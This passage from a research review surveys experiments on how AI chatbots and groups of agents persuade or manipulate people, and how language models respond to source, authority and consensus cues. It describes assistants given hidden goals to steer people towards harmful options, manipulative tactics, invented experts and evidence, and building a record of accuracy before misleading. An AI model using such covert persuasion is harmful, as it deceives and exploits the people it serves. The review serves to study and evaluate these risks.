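| 3: AI, participants sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, participants sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint, participants sure and correct | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, participants sure and correct | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
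| 4: AI, participants sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, participants sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The third experiment is the most informative about feedback because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. On the last question, the students had been 95% confident, on average, in their answer, which was correct. An adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of those who received feedback to abandon that answer.

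Following that adviser was still reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a listener starts by treating every level of adviser accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After the adviser gets its first four answers right, she should put the chance that its next answer is right at five in six. If it then contradicts one of her answers that has a 55% chance of being correct, and their mistakes are unrelated, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the adviser is right.

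As with a false consensus, the listener reasons soundly, but the adviser still exploits her. The researchers had decided in advance that the adviser would argue for the wrong answer on this question, so its record was no evidence that it was right. A persuader who wanted to mislead someone once could improve its chances by being accurate beforehand.

After four wrong answers, the same calculation gives odds of about 6 to 1 against the adviser, but 21% of people still followed it. That figure was not reliably above the 3% expected from chance switching, though the group was small. The first experiment gives stronger evidence of excessive trust. When people were unsure of their own answer, 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice from a source they said they distrusted. They also thought its errors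 were about as likely to be honest mistakes as deliberate deception.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% of participants and the always-right one 38%, a gap that could easily be chance. Participants could not see the record, so this result doesn't show that they ignored it. They also could not have inferred the adviser's accuracy from how often it agreed with them, because both advisers agreed with each participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two.

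Participants could have learned something about the adviser from its arguments, since they were less likely to accept wrong answers than right ones in the early conversations. But after resisting the adviser on one question, they trusted it no less on the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot about history or a relationship may never find out whether its answer was right.

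The students received no payment for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. People with money at stake, or with months to notice mistakes, might learn faster.

### Hints, human advisers and appeals to authority

The hints in the third experiment, which named an answer without giving reasons, show how much people rely on an AI's word alone. On the last question, hints persuaded 17% of participants and conversations persuaded 42%. When participants got feedback, they followed hints 25% of the time after four correct ones and 6% after four wrong ones. A track record can therefore work as a source cue without any argument. The gap between hints and conversations is harder to interpret, because participants read that the hints came from "an experimental AI assistant" but that their conversation partner was "an advisor".

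The difference between true and false answers is better evidence that reasons mattered. On the first question, before the AI had a track record, it persuaded 82% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 60% when it argued for the wrong one. Correct hints had no such advantage. In the groups without feedback, 25% of people accepted correct hints that contradicted their answer and 32% accepted incorrect ones. A source cue makes true and false claims alike more believable, so it cannot by itself explain why true claims persuaded more people in conversation.

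This preference largely disappeared among people who were unsure of their answer, presumably because they knew too little to spot a bad argument. Part of the preference may also come from the model, which gave up its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, and almost never when it was right.

The fourth experiment replaced some of the AI advisers with people. AI advisers secured agreement in 83% of all conversations and human advisers in 65%. A perfect record also helped the AI much more than it helped the humans, whose rate rose only from 45% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment did not control whether participants believed their adviser was an AI or a human, so these results do not establish that people trust machines more. Participants read only that they would talk with "an advisor". Of those who had an AI, 94% recognised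 it, but those who had a human were split almost evenly on which they had.

The human advisers also had to defend answers they often did not understand, and their messages were a quarter as long as the AI's. One explained a balloon's movement in an accelerating car by writing that helium "makes it defy gravity". Feedback might confirm that this answer was right without giving anyone a reason to trust the adviser's next explanation.

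Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with success. They had GPT-5.5 label more than 3,500 conversations for 14 features, including appeals to experts, research or institutions. Such appeals appeared in only about 6% of conversations. When an AI used one against someone who disagreed, its odds of success were 44% lower.

This does not show that citing experts backfires. The AI made more of these appeals when people disagreed with it, so resistance may have led to the appeals. The association was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the other features. The setting also limited how much citing experts could help. In the first experiment, the researchers told the model to keep messages casual and within 300 characters, which left little room for citations, and many of the questions could be argued with a calculation. Flattery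 predicted success more consistently, but the researchers did not assign it at random either.

### Claimed expertise and invented biographies

People may still be influenced by who is speaking even if an AI label makes no difference. Gallegos and colleagues called both the AI and the human an expert, so their main comparison tests whether people prefer human experts to AI experts and cannot measure the effect of expertise itself.

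Their comparison between the human label and no label comes closer, because no policy expert had written the message. This false credential added 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.0. But the credential was weak. Participants picked a number from 1 to 10 and then read a message from, for example, "policy expert #7", who had no name, employer or history. The messages also cited authorities of their own. The one on social media, for instance, cited a survey by the Pew Research Center and quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier. Participants saw these source cues whatever the label, so an anonymous expert may have added little.

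Teigen and colleagues varied expertise separately. Participants rated Robert's likelihood of taking the drug at 77 on a doctor's word and 71 on an average citizen's. Describing the AI as trained on medical data raised the rating from 56 to 57. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 50 people per label, though, a doctor's true advantage over an average citizen could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 13 points.

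The invented people in Ballot and colleagues' study had fuller but modest biographies. A communication student has no special authority on vaccines, and the three identities were about equally persuasive. If the human label did help, it was probably because it made the speaker seem human or impartial. An invented doctor might have had a larger effect or aroused more suspicion.

None of these experiments compared a chatbot with the same chatbot given an invented medical degree, a post at a named university or a fictitious record of correct predictions. According to Jones and colleagues, no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied an AI's stated or observed accuracy, and their own experiments used a real record of accuracy.

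In the conspiracy trials, the model could also invent evidence. An invented study gives the listener both a reason to believe the claim and a source to trust, and the trials did not vary the two separately, so their effects cannot be told apart.

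## Trials in which several AI agents agree

An operator can make one model speak as several agreeing agents instead of inventing an expert. In the following experiments, an agent is usually a chatbot with its own name and turn in a group chat. Such experiments could show how well synthetic consensus persuades people, but each extra agent usually adds new arguments as well as the appearance of wider agreement.

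### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, removed most of this problem by using the same script however many agents spoke. They had 94 people discuss whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. Participants talked with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. When there were several agents, they took turns presenting the scripted arguments, while a single agent presented all of them in the same order.

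When three agents disagreed with participants, they moved opinions 0.51 points towards their own side on a scale from 1 to 6. A single agent that disagreed moved opinions 0.16 points away from its side. The difference of 0.67 is large, but with just over thirty people in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. The number of agents made a clear difference on video games but none on self-driving cars.

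Five agents did not persuade people significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents unanimously opposing a person provoked reactance, which is resistance to persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom. People who met five agents reported more pressure to agree than those who met one, about 3.8 compared with 3.0 out of 7. Age may explain some of that difference, because the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average and younger people in it tended to report more pressure. The researchers did not measure reactance, and they report no significant difference in persuasion between five agents and three.

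Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents create social pressure but that people do not treat the agents' agreement as evidence. About a third of participants found the opposing arguments convincing, regardless of how many agents presented them. Six of the 30 people who had five agents mentioned feeling pressure, including one who compared the agents to a high-school clique. One of the 31 people who had a single agent mentioned pressure.

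This conclusion is plausible but not well established. One of the two questions about informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who gave in to pressure could also say yes. Participants gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversations, so pressure could be the whole explanation only if its effect lasted after the chat.

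### Three agents against one participant

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, kept the number of agents at three and varied how many opposed the participant. They randomly assigned 127 people in the UK and US to three groups:

- In the majority group, all three agents opposed the participant in all four rounds of discussion.
- In the minority group, one agent opposed the participant and two supported the participant throughout.
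- In the diffusion group, one agent opposed the participant at first. A second joined it in the third round and the last in the fourth.

Each participant discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, such as the claim that customers must always leave a tip. They rated each statement from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after every round. The table shows the average change in points by the end of the discussion. Total change ignores direction, while net change counts movement towards the opposing side as positive and movement away as negative.

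| Group | Factual, total | Factual, net | Value, total | Value, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 39.5 | 16.2 | 15.7 | 5.2 |
| Minority | 28.5 | 13.7 | 15.4 | −2.2 |
| Diffusion | 24.2 | 8.4 | 15.5 | −2.1 |

On factual questions, total change was significantly larger in the majority group than in either of the other two groups, but on value questions it was almost identical in all three. Lee and Lee suggest that people use agreement as a guide to accuracy when a question has a right answer, and rely on their own values when it does not.

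### Why a large change is not necessarily conformity

Total change cannot show conformity, because it also counts movement away from the majority. Suppose two people start at +20 and three agents argue against their position. One person moves to −20 and the other to +50. Their total changes are 40 and 30, an average of 35, but their average net change towards the agents' position is 5.

The same calculation, using the table's averages for the real groups, attributes about 28 of the majority group's 39.5 points to movement towards the agents and about 12 to movement away from them. In the minority group, the figures were 21 and 7. People facing three opponents therefore moved more in both directions than those facing one, but their net movement towards the agents was only 2.5 points greater. Given the published standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 points in favour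 of the lone opponent to 13 in favour of the majority.

In Lee and Lee's main statistical model, which covers both kinds of question and all four rounds, the majority's effect on total change is clear (p = .012), but its effect on net change just misses the conventional 5% threshold (p = .052). The majority group moved an estimated 4.0 points further towards the opposing side than the average of the three groups, with an interval from roughly 0 to 8. The evidence for larger changes of opinion is therefore strong and the evidence for conformity is weaker, although a result this close to the threshold does not rule out a directional effect.

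The model's other figures make conformity on factual questions look even less likely. Averaged over the four rounds, people moved 12.1 points towards three opponents and 13.1 towards one. Most of the majority's estimated directional effect comes from the value questions, where people moved slightly towards unanimous opponents and slightly away from a lone opponent. On those questions, the minority and diffusion groups had agents that agreed with them for most or all of the discussion, which may have strengthened their original views.

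One result does look more like conformity. On factual questions, 46% of the majority group switched sides at least once, compared with 26% of the minority group and 37% of the diffusion group. Differences this large could matter in practice, but they were not statistically significant (p = .14).

The study's minority and diffusion groups had the same treatment for the first two rounds, so any difference between them at that point was due to chance. After the second round, the minority group had moved 13.0 points towards the opposing agent on factual questions, while the diffusion group had moved 0.3 points away. This gap is five times the final net difference between the majority and minority groups.

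Even a clear net change could partly reflect learning. The agents opposed both correct and incorrect participants, so someone who started with a mistaken belief about koalas heard three agents give the correct answer. Lee and Lee instructed the agents to present invented facts when opposing a true statement. The main analysis does not separate people who started with a mistaken belief from those whom the agents talked out of a correct answer.

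### Watching other agents change their minds

The diffusion group moved 8.7 points towards the opposing side on factual questions during the last two rounds, as the other agents changed sides. The minority group moved less than one point further in those rounds. This suggests that a growing majority can persuade people, although Lee and Lee found no reliable difference between the groups in how opinions changed over time. Some participants said they felt they must have missed something when other agents joined the dissenter, while others found the sudden switches confusing.

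The diffusion group's confidence in its factual answers also rose by 28 points on a 100-point scale, twice as much as the minority group's. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. But the agents that switched also gave reasons, so participants received new arguments too.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a related experiment on eating habits, in which participants watched a second agent respond to the same persuader. They changed their attitudes more when this agent was persuaded than when it resisted. But those who saw it resist changed their attitudes less than a control group with no second agent. The difference between the two versions is therefore at least partly due to the resisting agent reducing persuasion, and does not measure how much a persuaded agent increases it.

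### More voices usually bring more content

Lee and Lee instructed each agent in the majority condition to agree briefly with the others and then "add a distinct reason". Participants in that condition therefore heard three agents give reasons against their view and none give reasons for it, while participants in the minority condition heard one agent argue against their view and two argue for it. In a second paper on the same participants, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee conclude that the structure of agreement affects people "independent of content". The experiment cannot support that conclusion because the content changed with the structure.

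*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports studies with 348 participants, in which AI advisers helped people predict incomes, reoffending and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Panels of three advisers improved accuracy compared with one adviser, but panels of five brought no further gain. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to follow them. These studies have the same confound, because each adviser gave its own explanation and larger panels therefore supplied more reasons.

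Each of these advisers was right 70% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the advisers were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. The researchers also did not assign the level of agreement at random, so the advisers may have agreed more often on easy cases, where trusting them was reasonable.

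A single agent that delivers everything the several agents say, with the same reasons, length and order, would be the control needed to resolve the confound. A remark such as "I agree with that point" would have to become something like "that point still stands", because the single agent has no other speaker to agree with. If three agents persuaded people more than this single agent did, the difference would come from the apparent agreement. Comparing the single agent with another that delivers only a third of the material would measure the effect of the added content and repetition.

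The table shows how close each experiment comes to isolating agreement.

| Study | Comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | One, three or five agents | Agents endorse one another |
| Lee and Lee | Three opponents or one | Reasons heard on each side |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | One, three or five advisers | Number of explanations |

Song and colleagues' single-agent group comes closest to the missing control because it heard all the scripted arguments. The remaining difference is that agents in the larger groups praised one another's points, and a host agent sometimes announced that they all agreed. Two participants said this made them feel like outsiders. The result may therefore depend on agents openly siding with one another, and three agents who never mentioned each other might have had less effect.

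### Agreement that carries no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of one AI system that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the system's overall advice, and others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. To isolate the effect of agreement, the researchers selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

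Seeing that the parts agreed made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing that they disagreed made no difference. Agreement was uninformative in this task, so any extra trust it produced counts as exploitation of a cue, even if following advice that is usually right improved some decisions. However, participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, and two assessments based on different evidence normally do support each other. The experiment also tested two parts of one system, so it does not show how people respond to separate agents that argue with them.

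### Forty rounds in a mixed group

People and AI agents may also form a consensus without anyone trying to persuade. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the members worked in random pairs and each described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions.

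| Share of AI agents | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

Adding a few agents to a group slightly strengthened a consensus that humans led. When agents made up a third or half of the group, humans and agents favored different styles of description. When agents made up three quarters, the group converged again, but on the agents' style. Groups described the shape with words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when humans led the consensus, and with words such as "triangle" and "square" when agents did.

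The agents began with unusually similar descriptions because they all ran on the same model, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. Switching to a smaller model, which was less consistent from round to round, raised consensus in the one-third condition from 0.53 to 0.73. A group of agents can therefore act like a coordinated bloc even if nobody tells them to agree. Chen and colleagues connect this possibility to warnings about swarms of malicious AI accounts.

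The game rewarded matching, so it made sense for people to adopt the most common wording whether or not they believed it. Participants in the group with the most agents agreed less with its final description than those in the group with the fewest, even though both groups reached a strong consensus. Judging by the numbers of people and agents in the analyses, each condition had only one group, and the group with 75% agents had six people. Some differences between conditions may therefore reflect the particular people in each group.

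### Whether the agents seem independent

Participants' reactions to a group of agents may depend on whether they think the agents reached their views separately. Some people in Lee and Lee's majority group felt reassured by the agreement, but others became suspicious. One wrote that it "looked coordinated or scripted" and asked why nobody raised a counterpoint. Lee and Lee report that people who inferred coordinated pressure often became more attached to their original view. When only one agent in the group opposed them, some participants dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and thought the opposing agent was more independent.

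If suspicion turns some participants against the agents' shared view while others adopt it, the two reactions partly cancel out. The average change could then be small even if the agents strongly influence people who suspect nothing. But the evidence for suspicion comes from comments participants wrote afterwards. Someone who had already rejected the agents' view might call the agents scripted to explain why, so the comments cannot show that suspicion caused the resistance.

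The suspicion was well founded, because all three agents ran on GPT-4o and Lee and Lee had told them which side to take, based on what the participant believed. Their agreement would therefore have been no evidence for that side even if they had run on three different models. Song and colleagues' agents also followed a script. Participants in both studies knew they were talking with AI, but neither team reports telling them that the agents shared a model or a script.

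Song and colleagues suggest that people already regard AI agents as products of one underlying system, so their agreement seems like repetition. This would explain why participants felt pressure without finding the arguments more convincing. But none of these trials randomly varied what participants believed about the agents' independence. An experimenter could tell half the participants that all the agents ran on one model and had instructions to agree, while leaving the conversation unchanged. This information should remove most of the effect of agreement if people take agreement as evidence, but leave much of it if they are responding to the discomfort of being outnumbered. The first prediction assumes that participants would apply the information better than the readers who gave several articles citing one expert almost as much weight as independent reports.

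## Automated tests: counting tactics and using models as listeners

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have automated parts of them. A language model can read thousands of conversations and count how often a chatbot uses a given tactic, which measures propensity. Researchers can also use a language model as the listener and see which cues change its answers. Both methods can cover many more cues than human trials can, but neither directly measures how much a cue changes what people believe.

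### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues combined automated counting with human participants. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in the UK, the US and India on three kinds of decision: whether to support a public policy, how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, and which of two health supplements to prefer. The funds and supplements were fictitious. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

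- **Cards.** Participants turned over six cards that favoured one side.
- **Covert goal.** Participants talked with the model, which had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Covert goal and tactics.** The model also had a hidden goal, and the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

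People who already leaned towards the promoted side, or had no preference, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. People who leaned the other way counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
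| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

A second language model then checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 8.8% of replies when the first model had only a covert goal, and in 30.3% when the first model was also instructed to use tactics.

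This increase had no detectable effect on beliefs about policy. Beliefs strengthened or flipped in 40% of people with the cards, 51% with the covert goal, and 53% with the covert goal and tactics. The last two figures differ by 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 6.

Participants could also act on their final view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. On policy, 34% signed after the cards, 39% after the covert-goal conversation and 40% after the one with tactics. In finance, 52%, 60% and 62% respectively invested their bonus. The instruction to use tactics made a significant difference to only three of the twelve belief and behaviour outcomes across the three topics. All three were beliefs about finance or health, where the judge did not count tactics.

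Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, so evaluations should measure both. The policy results support this, but they are a weak test of whether the tactics work. Even with instructions to use tactics, about 70% of the model's replies contained none. A reply that appeals to guilt may also have less room for evidence, which seems to persuade people most. The ban on deception was part of the covert-goal condition, so the two conditions may have differed in honesty as well as in tactics.

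The health results show how much efficacy depends on the control. The model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The researchers suggest that its safety training made it stilted on health, and participants rated it as less knowledgeable on that topic. But the health cards were also unusually persuasive. They presented their points as reviews from a focus group, whereas the policy cards summarised search results and the finance cards gave analysts' views. The control groups therefore saw different source cues, and a chatbot would look less persuasive when compared with reviews from several satisfied customers than when compared with a search summary.

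Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act on them, so a change in belief ratings may not reliably predict behaviour.

### What the count leaves out

The judge looked for appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning of other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt either their own perception or the people and institutions around them. Only pressure to conform is a frequency cue, and its definition requires pressure, so the judge might not count it if a chatbot calmly invented a poll in which 80% of people agreed with it.

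The list omits repetition and false expertise, although El-Sayed and colleagues' catalogue, from which the researchers drew the eight tactics, includes false expertise. Participants did rate whether the model kept making the same points, with averages of about 3.2 out of 5 on policy, 3.9 on finance and 4.1 on health, but people may notice repetition more when they are unconvinced. One listed tactic, making someone distrust the news, does work through a source cue, but it lowers the credibility of the chatbot's competitors rather than raising the chatbot's own. A model could still score zero on this test while citing made-up professors and majorities in every reply.

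Any measure of propensity depends on its list of tactics. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used a list of 40 techniques, including appeals to logic and evidence. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and a language model found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Logical appeal appeared in 69% of them. The rate of nearly 100%, compared with DeepMind's 8.8%, mainly means that the models gave reasons when people asked for advice.

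The comparisons within this audit are more informative. Of 372 popular human replies on Reddit to the same questions, 63% contained a technique. People used less logic than the models did, and more negative emotion and personal testimony. When told to be persuasive, the models used even more logic and framing, but the share of their replies that encouraged users to reflect fell by 18 percentage points, to about 4%.

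Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models persuade by prompting listeners to think carefully, while humans persuade through mental shortcuts. A list of techniques cannot establish this, because facts can work as shortcuts too. The audit also had no human listeners, so it did not measure how well the techniques persuade people.

### Why correlations between tactics and outcomes mislead

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their minds more in conversations that contained a particular tactic. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Maligning other groups and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change in beliefs.

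The researchers did not assign tactics to conversations at random, so their results do not show that fear and guilt backfire. As with the appeals to experts that Jones and colleagues counted, the model may have turned to guilt because the listener had already rejected its arguments. Suppose 1,000 people are open to persuasion and 1,000 are resistant. Without guilt, 60% of the open group and 20% of the resistant group change their minds, and guilt adds 5 points in each group. The model uses guilt on 100 open people and 500 resistant ones. Of those 600 people, 190 (32%) change their minds, compared with 640 (46%) of the other 1,400. Guilt appears to reduce persuasion by 14 points even though it increased persuasion in both groups.

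The positive correlations could mislead in the same way. Someone who complains about politicians gives the model a chance to malign them, and may have been easy to persuade anyway. Researchers could remove this problem only by randomising which tactics the model is allowed to use.

Simulated conversations provide some evidence that the listener affects how often a chatbot uses tactics. When language models played the participants, some with instructions to challenge the chatbot, the judge found tactics in 22.3% of replies when the chatbot had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was also given tactics. Both rates are more than twice those with real people. The researchers attribute the increase to how the simulated participants behaved, but they were also freer to give the chatbot adversarial instructions because no real person would read the replies.

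### How far to trust the judge

On a set of clear example replies, the judge agreed with outside experts' labels 95% of the time. It found 94% of the tactics, and 93% of the replies it flagged contained one.

These figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless examples. At that rate, false alarms could account for about half of the 8.8%, but not for much of the 30.3%. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was simply helping someone decide.

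Borderline cases were much harder. For each tactic, the researchers collected up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked two people without special training to label each one. The judge agreed with them only 57% of the time. In a small check, experts agreed with the judge more than with these labellers, but the agreement score was just 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge captures something more stable than lay opinion. But agreement this low is at least as likely to mean that nobody has a settled standard for borderline manipulation.

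False expertise might be easier to judge in one respect, because someone can look up whether a professor exists. But the judge would need access to the facts as well as the conversation, because the wording can be identical whether the professor is real or invented.

### Adding tactics to a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also tested whether tactics increase an assistant's influence beyond the effect of a hidden goal. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed them with a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or an assistant with the same kind of goal and a set of established psychological strategies.

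In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42% with the hidden goal, and 42% with the hidden goal and strategies. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 61% of cases with the hidden goal and about 60% with the hidden goal and strategies. The paper gives the neutral assistant's financial figure as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, but the hidden goal had a large effect by either figure.

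Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal can do as much harm without sophisticated tactics. However, they report strategy counts only for the assistant that was given the list of strategies, and the assistant with only a hidden goal may have chosen similar tactics without it. Each financial group had only about 40 people, so the true effect of adding strategies could plausibly be more than 10 points in either direction. The strategies may also have aroused suspicion. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people whose assistant had the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal.

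### Language models as listeners

With a language model in place of the human listener, a researcher can give the same listener every version of a claim and compare its answers, because the model keeps no memory between separate runs. A person who has read the claim signed by a professor can't then judge the unsigned version as if it were new.

*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), an early test of models as listeners, presented false information in the style of Twitter posts, blogs, news reports and research papers. Every tested model answered fewer questions correctly as the style became more credible. But a research paper also differs from a tweet in vocabulary and detail, so changing the style changed more than the apparent source.

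In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product. They kept the content constant and measured how attaching a source to each table changed the probability of each answer. All 13 models favored sourced information over unsourced information. Most favored governments and newspapers over individuals. All favored newspapers with more readers over those with fewer, and social media accounts with more followers over those with fewer. An academic title made little difference.

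When the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers usually favoured the same source as the models' behaviour, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly contradicted it. A model's answers about credibility therefore don't reliably predict which source it will follow.

### Source authority against evidence

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied both the source of a claim and the evidence for it. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then challenged each answer with a contrary claim. They attributed the contrary claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and cited one of four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The contrary claim itself stayed the same across all 16 combinations.

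Such a grid can separate the two effects because only the source changes along a row and only the evidence changes down a column. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source by itself produced larger changes. But the levels of evidence are only descriptions of studies, which the model cannot check, so they too may work partly as cues.

The main measure, Trust Elasticity, is harder to interpret. It is the number of steps a model moves towards the contrary claim, divided by the source level times the evidence level:

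trust elasticity = steps moved / (source level × evidence level).

One step counts as 1 for the weakest combination and as 1/16 for the strongest, so a model that moved one step in all 16 cases would average 0.27. Qi and Lerman report that all four models were nearly immune on clearly false claims, with averages from 0.02 for Qwen to 0.26 for Llama. Qwen hardly moved, but Llama's average is almost the same as that of a model that moved one step in every case, which is too much movement on a seven-point scale to call near-immunity.

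The models moved further on exaggerated claims and on reasonable claims stated in absolute language. Some of this movement may have been an improvement, since a model that strongly agrees with an overstated claim should become less certain. Each model also wrote its own contrary claims, so the differences between models partly reflect which model wrote better objections.

### Expert labels with the evidence held fixed

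Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested whether following a source made answers better or worse. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. The researchers then told each model, without giving reasons, that another assistant disagreed. They either left that assistant anonymous or described it as a specialist. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers after anonymous disagreement and 16.9% after disagreement from a specialist.

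The specialist label made four of the five models change their answers more often. But its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4, because some changes corrected mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answers more often with no detectable loss of accuracy, so counting how often a listener follows an expert does not measure harm.

Disagreement itself made all five models less accurate because none was selective enough about which answers it changed. For example, a model that got 900 of 1,000 questions right and then changed 10% of those correct answers would lose 90, so it would have to correct 90 of its 100 wrong answers to break even.

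The cleanest comparison attributed the same two-sentence argument to the anonymous assistant and to the specialist. The specialist label alone increased changes by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the increase averaged 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.3.

Models also reacted to information about reliability. When the description included a warning that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers, compared with 7.8% without the warning. It seems to have treated the label partly as evidence rather than simply following it.

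### Groups of experts

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested authority and agreement together by telling four models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. Larger groups had more influence, and experts had more than friends or other models. On reading questions, the models were wrong about 11% of the time without any group. They gave a wrong answer 37% of the time when told that nine experts had given it, and 16% when told that nine language models had.

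Each group was right half the time by design, so its answer carried no information and any average effect counts as exploitation. But the models could not know this. If nine experts were independent and each right 60% of the time, the odds in favour of their shared answer would be about 38 to 1. A model that is right 89% of the time has odds of about 8 to 1 on its own answer, so it should have followed the experts whenever they disagreed with it. The models followed them much less often than that. Whether they trusted the experts too much or too little depends on whether the cue is judged by its real information value or its face value. The groups were always unanimous, like Asch's, so the experiment cannot detect conformist bias.

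### Citations that make models doubt the truth

An invented citation is another false source cue. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or fabricated citations to more than 110,000 true and false claims and tested seven models. A fabricated citation on a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by 3 to 22 points compared with no citation. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

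In three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, fabricated citations increased errors on true claims and reduced them on false ones, as would happen if citations made the models more sceptical of everything. In three others, fabricated citations increased errors on both kinds of claim, which looks more like confusion. Khurana and colleagues describe the effect of the citations as the influence of authority, but a model that simply deferred to a citation should have become more willing to accept a true claim.

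Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so detecting fakes cannot be the whole explanation. The automated judge may also have sometimes counted accepting a fake source as an error even when the model got the claim right. Khurana and colleagues found good agreement on a sample of 1,500 answers, but a single error label cannot distinguish a mistake about the claim from one about its source, so a test of false expertise should score the two separately.

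### Repetition and the choice of model

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79% while keeping most of the original preferences.

Whether repetition also makes a claim seem truer depends on the model. Bouleimen and colleagues told four small models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each, with one post repeated in every feed. The models then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The table gives the average difference in ratings between repeated and new posts.

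| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
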